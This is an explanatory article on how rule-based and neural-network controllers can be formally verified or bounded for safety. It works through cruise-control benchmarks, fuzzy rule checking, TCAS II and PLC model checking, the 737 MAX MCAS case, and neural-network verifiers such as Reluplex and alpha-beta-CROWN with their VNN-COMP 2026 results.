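# Can rule-based and learned controllers without mechanistic models be verified and bounded for safety?

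## What does it mean to verify or bound a controller without a mechanistic model?

A controller is a device or program that receives measurements of a physical system, called the plant, and sends commands back to it. It may do this many times a second in a car, or every few hours when dosing a drug. The plant could be a car, an aircraft or a patient's blood glucose. The controller and plant react to each other over time, forming a closed loop. The classical way to design a controller starts from a mechanistic model, which is a set of equations, usually from physics, chemistry or physiology, that describe how and why the plant's state changes. Many controllers are designed without one. Rule-based controllers follow explicit if-then rules that people wrote from experience. Learned controllers, usually neural networks, are trained on data or rewards.

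A controller without a mechanistic model may perform very well even when its makers can't explain why. Verifying it means showing that the closed loop meets a precise requirement. Bounding it means showing that the closed loop will stay within a limit, or enforcing that limit, even if nobody can predict what the controller will do within it.

### One car behind another

Adaptive cruise control is a common test case in this literature, with both rule-based and learned versions. A car, called the ego car, follows another in the same lane and must choose its acceleration. The rule-based version, as in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020), has two modes. It holds the speed the driver has set while the gap to the car ahead is large enough, and otherwise it controls the gap.

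The learned version replaces the rule with a neural network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe one in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. It takes five inputs (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed) and outputs an acceleration command, updated every 0.1 seconds. A person can't tell from the weights what will happen when the car ahead brakes.

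A specification states precisely what the closed loop must always or never do. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague to check. The competition instead requires that the gap never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the ego car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. A car that violates this specification is too close, but it may still be far from crashing.

The operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which the controller may run and the claimed guarantees apply. Here it is narrow. The ego car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the lead car at 32 to 32.2, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres between them. The lead car then slows with a commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the domain covers only the first 5 seconds. It excludes rain, a third car cutting in, and anything that happens later.

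Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write down the general problem. Time runs in steps of length δ. With x for the state of the plant (positions, speeds and so on), u(x) for the controller's command and F for the plant's own equations, the rule for one step is

next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where the matrix B fixes how commands enter the plant and ε is a disturbance, free to take any value in a stated set. Apply the rule to all permitted starting states at once, again and again up to some final step, and the result is the reachable set: every state that the closed loop can enter in that time. The system is safe if the reachable set never touches the unsafe states and if, where there is a goal, every start leads into the goal at some step. Cruise control needs only the part about avoiding.

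In that formula, u can be any function, including a rule table or a network that nobody understands, but somebody has to supply F.

### Where a model can be missing

"Without a mechanistic model" can mean that the controller doesn't contain such a model, that the process that produced the controller didn't use one, or that whoever has to check the controller doesn't have one.

The mechanistic model can be absent from the controller. The competition's benchmarks include a simple model of a steered car whose controller is a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The designers trained the network to imitate a model predictive controller, which uses the plant's equations at every step to look ahead and choose the best command. The finished network does not contain those equations. Three of the four competing tools proved that the network brings the car into the goal region within 10 seconds.

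A controller can also be designed without equations. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019) presents a cruise controller learned from recordings of people, who drive without solving differential equations. SpaceEx, a program that computes reachable sets, could still check the result. In a similar case from the competition, a robot must get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Its standard controller was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earn. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved that the robot avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal. The checkers needed the robot's equations of motion for this proof, but the controller's designers did not need to have used them.

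If the checkers have no mechanistic model, they have no F to put into the formula and cannot compute a reachable set. The survey *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) argues that when a controller works from camera images, it is unreasonable to expect a formal model of its surroundings, and that checkers can at best hope for recorded data, a realistic simulator or a generative model. So the third absence, the checkers' lack of a model, matters most for verification.

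The model used to check a controller can also be slightly wrong, which may change the verdict. *NNV* (2020), which introduced a verification tool of that name, trained a cruise-control network, again with five layers of 20 neurons, and checked it for 5 seconds after the lead car brakes hard. On a linear model of the two cars, the network kept its distance when the lead car started at 27 to 30 metres per second, but failed at 24 to 27. The paper then checked the same network with a small friction term restored to the equations, which takes about 0.045 metres per second squared off each car's acceleration at 30 metres per second. The verdict became "unsafe" for every starting speed, which the paper calls surprising. The linear model ran in discrete steps and the other in continuous time, so friction may not be the only cause of the change.

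The competition benchmark includes the same friction term and a network of the same shape, and all four tools returned "safe" on it. The different operating domain probably explains this result. In the competition, the lead car brakes at 2 instead of 5 and starts faster than the ego car. The initial gap also exceeds the required distance by at least 26 metres, whereas in *NNV* the excess could be as little as 6. Saying that a controller has been verified therefore means little without specifying the plant model and the starting states.

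### Four kinds of assurance

The strongest kind of verification is a proof that covers every permitted starting state and disturbance. For most plants, nobody can compute the reachable set, the set of all states the system can reach, exactly. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system can't reach one. A tool that works this way is sound, meaning that it never reports an unsafe system as safe. On the cruise-control benchmark, the four tools took between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds to produce such a proof, although one of them, immrax, treated the network as reacting continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

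A sound verification tool can also return a third verdict, "unknown". A spacecraft-docking controller in the competition looked stable in simulation, but CORA's over-approximation grew so large over the 40 seconds in question that the result was inconclusive. Another tool, JuliaReach, also failed to prove the full case and succeeded only with half the range of starting speeds. Akinwande and colleagues say scalability is still the central obstacle.

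Even a finished proof applies to the real machine only so far as its equations fit the machine, and only within the operating domain. It often covers only a limited time as well. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, attributes this limit to errors that compound as a tool computes reachable sets step by step, which prevents tools of this type from covering unlimited horizons. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. A proof for unlimited time needs something else, typically an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside.

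A probabilistic guarantee is also a theorem, but its conclusion includes a failure rate. For the cruise control, it might be that, with 99.9% confidence, at most one drive in a thousand will break the gap rule. The premises usually include a sample of drives and the assumption that future drives come independently from the same source. Such a guarantee does not rule out the one bad drive, which may be the drive with the lorry. It also no longer holds when the source changes, as it does when winter comes. However, probabilistic methods can be used more widely. Tran and Xiang point to random-sampling methods that estimate how often a network fails with less computation than a systematic search through all its inputs.

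Often nobody can justify that assumption about the source, because engineers picked the test scenarios by hand or because the simulator only approximates real roads. The evidence is then only a statistical record of test runs and their outcomes. How far it supports a claim about real use depends on how well the tests represent that use, which is a matter of judgement. Good test results can also hide unsafe behaviour. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind, and it performed very well on average. Using their verifier, they then found that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. They write that they found the problem only through verification.

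The *NNV* tool's verdicts reflect the same caution. When an over-approximation leaves a possible violation open, the tool simulates the system from 1,000 random starts. If any run breaks the specification, the verdict is "unsafe", since one violation is enough to show that. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", because clean runs don't prove the controller safe. Engineers call the deliberate search for a violation falsification. Tran and Xiang value it because it still works on systems with cameras and other perception components, which were too large for the proof methods they surveyed.

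The fourth kind is a limit enforced while the controller runs. Examples are a speed governor and a clip that caps commands at a set size. A more elaborate version is a supervisor, a separate device that overrides the controller's commands to keep the plant in a safe set. A monitor only raises an alarm, so it enforces nothing by itself. A limit can work without anyone understanding the controller, but someone has to show that it is tight enough, which again takes knowledge of the plant. The limiting device also has its own sensors and actuators, which can fail. And a controller can stay within its limits and still do its job badly.

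### Auditing the controller and bounding the loop

Much of what people call verification examines only the controller. For neural networks this is called open-loop verification, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines it as showing that no input in a set X produces an output in a set P of forbidden outputs. For the cruise control, one might show that the network never commands acceleration when the gap is under 52 metres. The counterpart for a rule-based controller is reading the rules for gaps and contradictions.

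An audit like that can be complete without showing that the car is safe. Suppose an auditor has proved that the controller, whether a rule or a network, always brakes as hard as it can when the gap is too short. The ego car is closing on a slower car at 20 metres per second with 30 metres to go. If the brakes manage 8 metres per second squared, shedding that speed takes 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres and the cars do not touch. If a wet road cuts braking to 5 metres per second squared, it takes 40 metres and they collide. The controller gives the same command in both cases, but the outcome also depends on the plant (the physical system being controlled), which the audit did not examine. This is why Teuber and colleagues hold that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of a controlled system, and use it as one premise in a larger argument whose other premises concern the physics.

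### A plant in one line

The converse also holds: sometimes one can bound the loop without auditing the controller at all. Consider a plant whose state is a single number x, with the rule

next x = a·x + 0.1·u

Suppose the command u lies between −1 and 1, clipped if necessary, and the plant is safe as long as |x| is at most 1. For example, x could be a room's temperature relative to its set point, in units of the largest tolerable deviation, and u could be heating or cooling. The number a is the fraction of the deviation that remains after one step without heating or cooling.

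Let a = 0.9, so that a tenth of any deviation disappears at each step. If |x| is at most 1 now, then one step later it is at most 0.9·1 + 0.1·1 = 1, and the same holds for every later step. The safe set is therefore invariant, and the proof depends only on the size of the controller's commands. The controller could be a fuzzy rule base, a network with a billion weights, a random number generator or a program designed to overheat the room. With the command stuck at u = 1, x rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1 without passing it.

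This proof covers all cases for unlimited time, but it relies on a limit enforced at run time and requires the room to start in the safe set. The only fact it needs about the plant is that *a* lies between 0 and 0.9, which is much less than a full mechanistic model of the walls, windows and heater.

The proof leaves no margin, so an outside disturbance that adds 0.01 per step can carry x from 1 to 1.01. Tightening the clip so that u stays within 0.9 fixes this, since 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, but it makes the heater weaker. If a is larger than 0.9 and the original clip stays in place, whether x stays in the safe set depends on the controller.

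## Can a rule-based controller be verified by checking its rules?

If a plant doesn't settle by itself, its safety depends on the commands it receives. A rule-based controller is attractive here because a person can read it. It has a limited number of rules, each written for a reason, so careful reading ought to show whether the controller is safe. Researchers even convert trained networks into decision trees, a kind of rule set, partly to gain this advantage.

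### From an operator's words to a command

Lee's history of fuzzy control in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990) starts with two theoretical papers by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, followed by work on a laboratory-built steam engine. Mamdani's *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (1974) describes how a digital computer ran this engine by interpreting a set of rules. A human operator had stated the rules in words, as Mamdani and Assilian explained in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999). They had planned to study how people might interact with a learning controller, but the operator's rules alone worked "far better than expected". Engineers have since used fuzzy rules in cement plants and for dosing insulin.

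A driver's rule might be "if the gap is short and we are closing fast, brake hard". The word "short" has no sharp edge, so a fuzzy controller gives it a membership function, which turns a measured gap into a number between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits. The number is a matter of degree and not a probability. Suppose that a gap of 30 metres or less is short to degree 1, a gap of 50 metres or more is short to degree 0, and the degree falls along a straight line in between. "Long" gets the remainder, so the two always add up to 1. In the same way, the closing speed is "fast" to degree 0 at zero and to degree 1 at 10 metres per second, and "slow" gets the remainder. The controller has three rules:

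- If the gap is short and the closing speed is fast, brake at 4 metres per second squared.
- If the gap is short and the closing speed is slow, brake at 1.
- If the gap is long, accelerate at 1.

Now the sensors report a gap of 35 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second. The gap is short to degree 0.75 and long to degree 0.25, and the closing speed is fast to degree 0.6 and slow to degree 0.4. For "and", the controller takes the smaller of the two degrees, so the rules fire with strengths 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25. The command is the average of their conclusions, weighted by strength:

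(0.6·(−4) + 0.4·(−1) + 0.25·1) / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.25) = −2.04

The car brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. In a Mamdani controller, the rules' conclusions are fuzzy too. "Brake hard" is a hump-shaped curve over a range of accelerations. Each rule's firing strength sets the height at which its curve is cut off, and the controller's command is the centre of gravity of all the cut curves combined.

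These rules are enough to prove that the command stays between −4 and 1 for any sensor readings, because a weighted average never leaves the range of the values that go into it.

### Gaps and conflicts

A rule set can be checked for completeness and consistency without examining the plant. It is complete if at least one rule applies in every situation, and consistent if no two rules that apply together give incompatible commands. The fuzzy controller above is complete because the degrees for short and long add up to 1, as do those for fast and slow, so some rule always fires.

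A cruder cruise controller might have three rules with sharp thresholds. Rule 1 is to brake if the gap is under 30 metres and the car is closing on the one ahead. Rule 2 is to accelerate if the gap is over 50 metres. Rule 3 is to brake if the car is above the speed limit. Each rule sounds sensible. The gap can fall in three ranges, the car may or may not be closing, and it may or may not be above the limit, so there are twelve possible situations.

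| Gap | Closing? | Within the speed limit | Above the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | Yes | Brake | Brake |
| Under 30 m | No | No rule applies | Brake |
| 30 to 50 m | Yes | No rule applies | Brake |
| 30 to 50 m | No | No rule applies | Brake |
| Over 50 m | Yes | Accelerate | Accelerate and brake |
| Over 50 m | No | Accelerate | Accelerate and brake |

No rule covers distances from 30 to 50 metres unless the car is speeding, so the car's behaviour there depends on a default that nobody chose. If the software repeats its last command, and that command came from rule 2, the car accelerates through the whole range towards the car in front. The table also shows a gap in the rules that is easier to overlook. Rule 1 does nothing when a car follows 10 metres behind another at the same speed, because the car is not closing on the one ahead.

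The conflict arises when the gap is long and the car is speeding. If a program runs its rules in order and each one overwrites the command, rule 3 sets the final command because it comes last. If somebody swaps rules 2 and 3, the speeding car accelerates. A fuzzy controller would average the two conclusions. If rule 2 accelerates at 2 and rule 3 brakes at 2, the result is zero and the car keeps speeding. Averaging smooths the command but makes the conflict harder to notice.

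Both defects are easy to repair. If rule 3 overrides rule 2 and the car holds its speed wherever no rule applies, each of the twelve situations has exactly one command. A person can check twelve situations by eye, but real rule sets are far too large for that.

### What checkers find in real rule sets

TCAS II is a collision-avoidance system that the US aviation authority requires on most commercial aircraft entering American airspace. When another aircraft comes too close, it advises the pilot to climb or descend. Its requirements fill a 400-page document, written as a hierarchy of states with conditions for moving between them. Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson checked an early version by taking pairs of conflicting transitions with the same trigger and testing whether the conditions for both could hold at once. They found conditions under which the system could either raise or lower its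 sensitivity level, which sets how much airspace it guards. This method takes little computation, but it can flag conflicts in states that the system never enters, and it misses conflicts between transitions with different triggers.

Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, used a heavier method, model checking. A model checker explores every state a system can reach and either proves that a property always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. They translated about 30% of the document, the part that picks the advice for the pilot, into a model with 227 yes-or-no variables and roughly 10⁶⁵ possible states. No computer could check these one at a time, so their checker, SMV, represented whole sets of states as compressed logical formulas. Each check took between 1 and 6.5 minutes.

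Arithmetic caused most of the trouble. In early attempts, the researchers mapped altitudes to the range 0 to 15, which gave invalid results because 400 feet and 1,000 feet could become the same number. They later restored full precision by encoding the numbers differently. But the compressed formulas can't represent multiplication efficiently, so the researchers let two calculated quantities take any value.

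One requirement was that the system must never advise a pilot to descend faster when the aircraft is less than 1,450 feet above the ground. The checker found that it could, because a typing error had put "greater than" in place of "less than or equal to", and the prohibition lasted for only one step. One of the team had already spotted the error while translating. In another counterexample, the system advises a descent, then a faster descent, and then reverses to "climb" while the display still shows a target of at least 1,500 feet per minute downwards. As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this before. All of these findings concern preliminary versions of the document, and the team did not know whether later versions had the same defects.

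Two other counterexamples were false alarms. The model allowed the part of the system that tracks the other aircraft to do things the full specification forbids, such as switching from "climb faster" to "descend faster" in a single step. Once Chan and colleagues ruled that out, the violations disappeared.

Industrial plants have many more programs, but smaller ones. Their interlocks and emergency stops often run on programmable logic controllers, and engineers often write the rules as ladder diagrams, which look like circuits of relays. The controller reads its inputs, works through the diagram from top to bottom, sets its outputs and starts again. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) translates such a diagram into a loop whose inputs can take any value on each pass. To prove that a property holds for any number of passes, the tool shows that the property holds for the first few,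 and that whenever it has held for a few passes in a row, it also holds on the next.

On 241 labelled program variants from a public benchmark suite, the tool proved 127 safe and gave no wrong verdicts. Every proof needed only two passes. The tool can find bugs that depend on a longer history, but it can't prove that such bugs are absent. It also rejects programs that use unsupported constructs. It accepted 115 of 413 programs from public GitHub repositories. Dantas and colleagues used those programs to test their translation, so the result doesn't estimate how many industrial programs are faulty.

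Dantas and colleagues use a running example of a stairwell light, which ships with a commercial controller board. Pressing a button should switch the light on if it is off, and off if it is on. One rule sets the switch if it is off, and the next resets it if it is on. When someone presses the button while the light is off, the first rule sets the switch and the second resets it in the same pass, so the button can never turn the light on. They remark that nothing in the drawing shows this. An engineer would read both rules as correct, and the defect comes entirely from their order.

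Order also matters in programs with more at stake. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN checked the program that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. Across CERN's projects, discrepancies between programs and their written requirements arose most often because the requirements were incomplete, while the program did what the engineers wanted. Programming bugs were a less common cause. For example, one requirement sets an output when a first signal is on, another resets it when a second signal is on, and neither covers the case where both are on. The order of two lines in the program then determines the output, perhaps without the programmer realizing it.

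The GSI program also used Siemens functions whose code the company keeps secret. The people verifying the program had to write their own versions from the documentation and from simulations. They verified that these versions match the originals in the simulated scenarios, so the proof about the whole program depends partly on a sample of tests.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give examples but no totals. A count is available from Finland's nuclear industry. In *Model-Checking I&C Logics*, Pakonen reports that the research centre VTT has checked control logic for Finnish reactors since 2008 and had found 66 confirmed design issues by 2020, some in systems that had already been tested. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation* uses a slightly smaller set of issues and reports that 21 of them (37%) could make a system act without a justified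 reason. Testers usually check that a system acts when it should, and checking that it never acts when it shouldn't is much harder because the number of situations to try is enormous. The count does not show how many issues the checkers missed, or how many of the 66 would have caused harm.

Checking rules by machine is therefore worthwhile and works at industrial scale, but none of these proofs covers the plant. Chan and colleagues say they could not verify that two aircraft will avoid colliding if the pilots follow the advice, because the specification contains too little about aircraft and pilots.

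### Sound rules in an unsafe loop

The repaired cruise controller is complete and consistent, but it can still crash with every rule working as written. Suppose the car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second, within the speed limit, with a stationary queue ahead. Rule 2 makes it accelerate until the gap is 50 metres. The car then holds its speed until the gap is 30 metres, when rule 1 applies the brakes. Even if we ignore the speed gained under rule 2, stopping from 30 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes 30²/(2·8) = 56 metres, so the car hits the queue at more than 20 metres per second.

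The number 30 in rule 1 depends on an assumption about speed, brakes and tyres that the rule's author never wrote down, and comparing the rules with one another can't test that assumption.

Rules can also be harmless one by one and dangerous in alternation. Let y be a plant's deviation from its target now and z its deviation one step ago. Suppose that under a first rule the closed loop follows

next y = y − 0.5·z

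and under a second rule

next y = −y − 0.5·z

Under either rule alone, any deviation shrinks to zero. Starting from y = 1 and z = 0, the first rule gives 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. A controller could instead use the second rule when y and z have the same sign and the first rule otherwise. This rule set is complete and consistent, since exactly one rule applies in every state. But the controller keeps switching between the rules, so each reverses the other's effect, and from the same start the deviation runs 1, −1.5, −2, 2.75, 3.75, −5.125 and grows without limit.

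Control theorists have a condition that excludes this for fuzzy rules whose conclusions are equations, a kind that Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno introduced in 1985. Each plant rule describes the plant in one region, such as low speed or high speed, by a local linear model: next x = A·x + B·u, where x is the state as a list of numbers, u is the command, and A and B are matrices for that region. The controller has matching rules of the form u = −K·x. Substituting the command into the model gives next x = G·x, where G = A − B·K. Each pair of a plant rule and a controller rule that can fire together has its own G.

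The loop is stable if a single symmetric matrix P exists such that xᵀPx is positive for every x other than zero and

GᵀPG − P is negative definite for every G

The quantity xᵀPx behaves like stored energy, and the condition requires it to fall at every step under every local model. When several rules fire at once, the next state is a weighted average of the local models' predictions, and the energy of an average is never more than the largest energy among the states being averaged. So the energy also falls for every blend of rules and every order of switching. No such P exists for the two alternating rules above, because alternating them makes the deviation grow.

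Standard software searches for P quickly, even with many rules. If it finds one, the proof holds for all time, and every set of states with xᵀPx below a fixed value is an invariant. If such a set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the loop is safe as well as stable. If the software finds no P, the loop may still be stable, because some stable loops have no single P that works for all their models.

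The proof requires matrices A and B for every region. These matrices are a plant model, whether they come from physics or from measurements. Mamdani and Assilian ran their steam engine without such matrices, but also without such a proof.

### A limit on each command and none on the total

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a short, readable rule can go badly wrong. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to keep the nose from rising too far. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, with no limit on the number of activations. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS activated again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after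 they released it.

Whether a limit on each command also limits their combined effect depends on the system being controlled. A heated room loses some of its extra warmth between commands, so repeated small commands can't raise its temperature indefinitely. A stabiliser stays where the last command left it. If MCAS moves it by 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse 2 degrees, half a degree remains. After five such rounds, the stabiliser has moved 2.5 degrees, as far as one full activation would move it.

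The rule also took its angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered it until they lost control. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

This rule would have passed a check for completeness and consistency, because in every situation it either applied or didn't, and it contradicted no other rule. A model checker could have found the repetition within a few steps, but only if someone had specified a limit on the total movement and let the sensor reading differ from the true angle. Deciding to specify these requires thinking about the aircraft and how its parts fail.

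Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. It lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle rises too high, and never lets it move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Engineers can check the first two changes in the software alone, but to check the third they need to know how much force the tail surfaces produce at each airspeed.

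## What can be proved about a trained network on its own?

An engineer can read the rule behind MCAS and ask what it leaves out, but a trained network has no written rule to read. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, which are numbers set during training, and no single weight corresponds to a reason. Programs therefore have to do the checking. They can do it because, once training ends, the network is a fixed formula built from simple steps.

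Open-loop verification of a network has a standard form. Each input may vary between a lower and an upper limit, so the permitted inputs fill a box. The verifier must show that

F(x) > 0 for every x in the box

where F is the network followed by a short calculation that expresses the property. To show that the cruise controller brakes whenever the gap is under 52 metres, F would be the commanded acceleration with its sign reversed. A single x in the box with F(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample and refutes the property.

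### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The field's founding case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X is newer than TCAS II, and its developers compute its advice by optimisation, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu gives advice on whether to turn. This advice filled a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

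The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers used a few discrete values for each of the last two and trained one network for every combination, so each network has five inputs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The option with the lowest score becomes the advisory. Each network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 neurons in total.

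Earlier certification work on such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) argue that this is not enough for a network, which could still give bad advice at inputs between the simulated ones. They wrote ten properties and built a verifier, also called Reluplex, to check whether prototypes of the networks satisfy them.

Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and requires that the network never output "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours in total. Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower, and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst of the five scores. Reluplex proved this for one network and found counterexamples for the other 35 it tested.

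### On or off

Each of the 300 neurons computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the total. If the total is positive, the neuron is on and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is off and outputs 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, and the standard simplex method can quickly determine whether any input that produces that pattern is a counterexample. Checking every pattern this way is impractical because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

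Katz and colleagues report that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that quickly found counterexamples in every network would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

One of those problems is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Edoardo Manino turned 100 such formulas into networks for a benchmark, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The basic trick takes one line. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the clause "a or b or not c". The neuron

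ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each clause, the outputs add up to 0 only if the whole formula is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so further neurons can exclude those values. Whoever can search this network for inputs that bring both sums to 0 can solve the formula.

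NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and trained networks are often easier to verify. For every neuron, Reluplex stores the value before the ReLU and the value after it, and at first allows the two to be mismatched. It then repairs the mismatches one by one with simplex steps. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the limits derived along the way determined whether each remaining neuron was on or off.

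The proofs still took a long time. Proving Property 1, which caps the score of "clear of conflict" for a distant, slower intruder, took Reluplex about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. On eight simple queries with counterexamples, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within the four-hour limit, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

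### Bounding the output

Today's leading verifiers first try to settle the question without splitting the problem into cases. They compute bounds on each neuron's value from the bounds on the previous layer, layer by layer up to the output. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a network with two neurons. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron is off and f(x) equals x. For x from 1 to 2, both neurons are on and f(x) stays at 1. The true output range for inputs from 0 to 2 is therefore 0 to 1.

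Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, but the interval is three times as wide as the true range. The upper bound combines the first neuron's value at x = 2 with a second-neuron value of 0, which occurs only up to x = 1. A verifier using these bounds could not prove that f(x) is greater than −0.5, although it is.

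Splitting the range at x = 1 and keeping x as a symbol makes the bound exact. On the left half, f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1. On the right half, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1, because the x terms cancel. Splitting alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic on the right half still gives a range from 0 to 2.

The verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) combines both ideas for large networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it encloses each step of the calculation between two linear functions, one below and one above. It substitutes these into one another until only the network's inputs remain, which gives a bound of the form

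F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box

The expression a·x + b is smallest when each input is at its lower limit if its coefficient in a is positive, and at its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. If this minimum is above zero, the property holds in the whole box.

In the small example, the second neuron receives z = x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. On that range, ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line α·z, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting the upper line gives f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0. Substituting the lower line gives f(x) ≤ x − α·(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α. Raising α from 0 to 1 lowers this bound from 2 to 1, the exact maximum of f. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to such slopes, which the tool adjusts step by step to tighten its bounds.

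Here the right slope makes splitting unnecessary. In a network with thousands of neurons, some slack usually remains. If the bound is still not good enough, the tool splits the problem, bounds each part separately, discards the parts it has proved, and splits the rest again. This procedure is called branch and bound. The β stands for multipliers that bring the condition of a split, such as "this neuron is on", into the calculation of the bound.

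A verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron. Splitting inputs suits a network with five inputs. An image classifier may have 3,072, and halving the range of each once would give 2³⁰⁷² parts, so verifiers usually split such networks at the neurons. The number of parts can still become very large, but a graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of them at once.

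This has made more verification tasks feasible. The yearly verification competition now covers the ten ACAS Xu properties with 186 tasks, each limited to 116 seconds. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, including those on which Reluplex had timed out.

### What the competition measures

The competition, VNN-COMP, took place in Lisbon in July 2026. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, and the extended track had six more with 245 tasks. Some of the networks classify images, malware or sentences. Others detect objects, predict the wear of aircraft parts or power flows in electricity grids, or control vehicles. Most image tasks concern local robustness, meaning the verifier must show that the network's label for one picture stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit.

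α,β-CROWN came first, with 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks solved, or 94%. "Solved" covers both proofs (1,982) and valid counterexamples (1,182). Close behind, with 3,108, was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, a French tool, came third with 2,679.

The 94% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Nearly a third of them come from one benchmark with small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without that benchmark its share is 91%. Its results on single benchmarks vary much more:

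| Benchmark | Networks | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks, 13,000 parameters each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 parameters each | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 | one image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | two image classifiers, 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
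| Vision transformers | two image classifiers, 68,000 and 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | six image classifiers | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | three image classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

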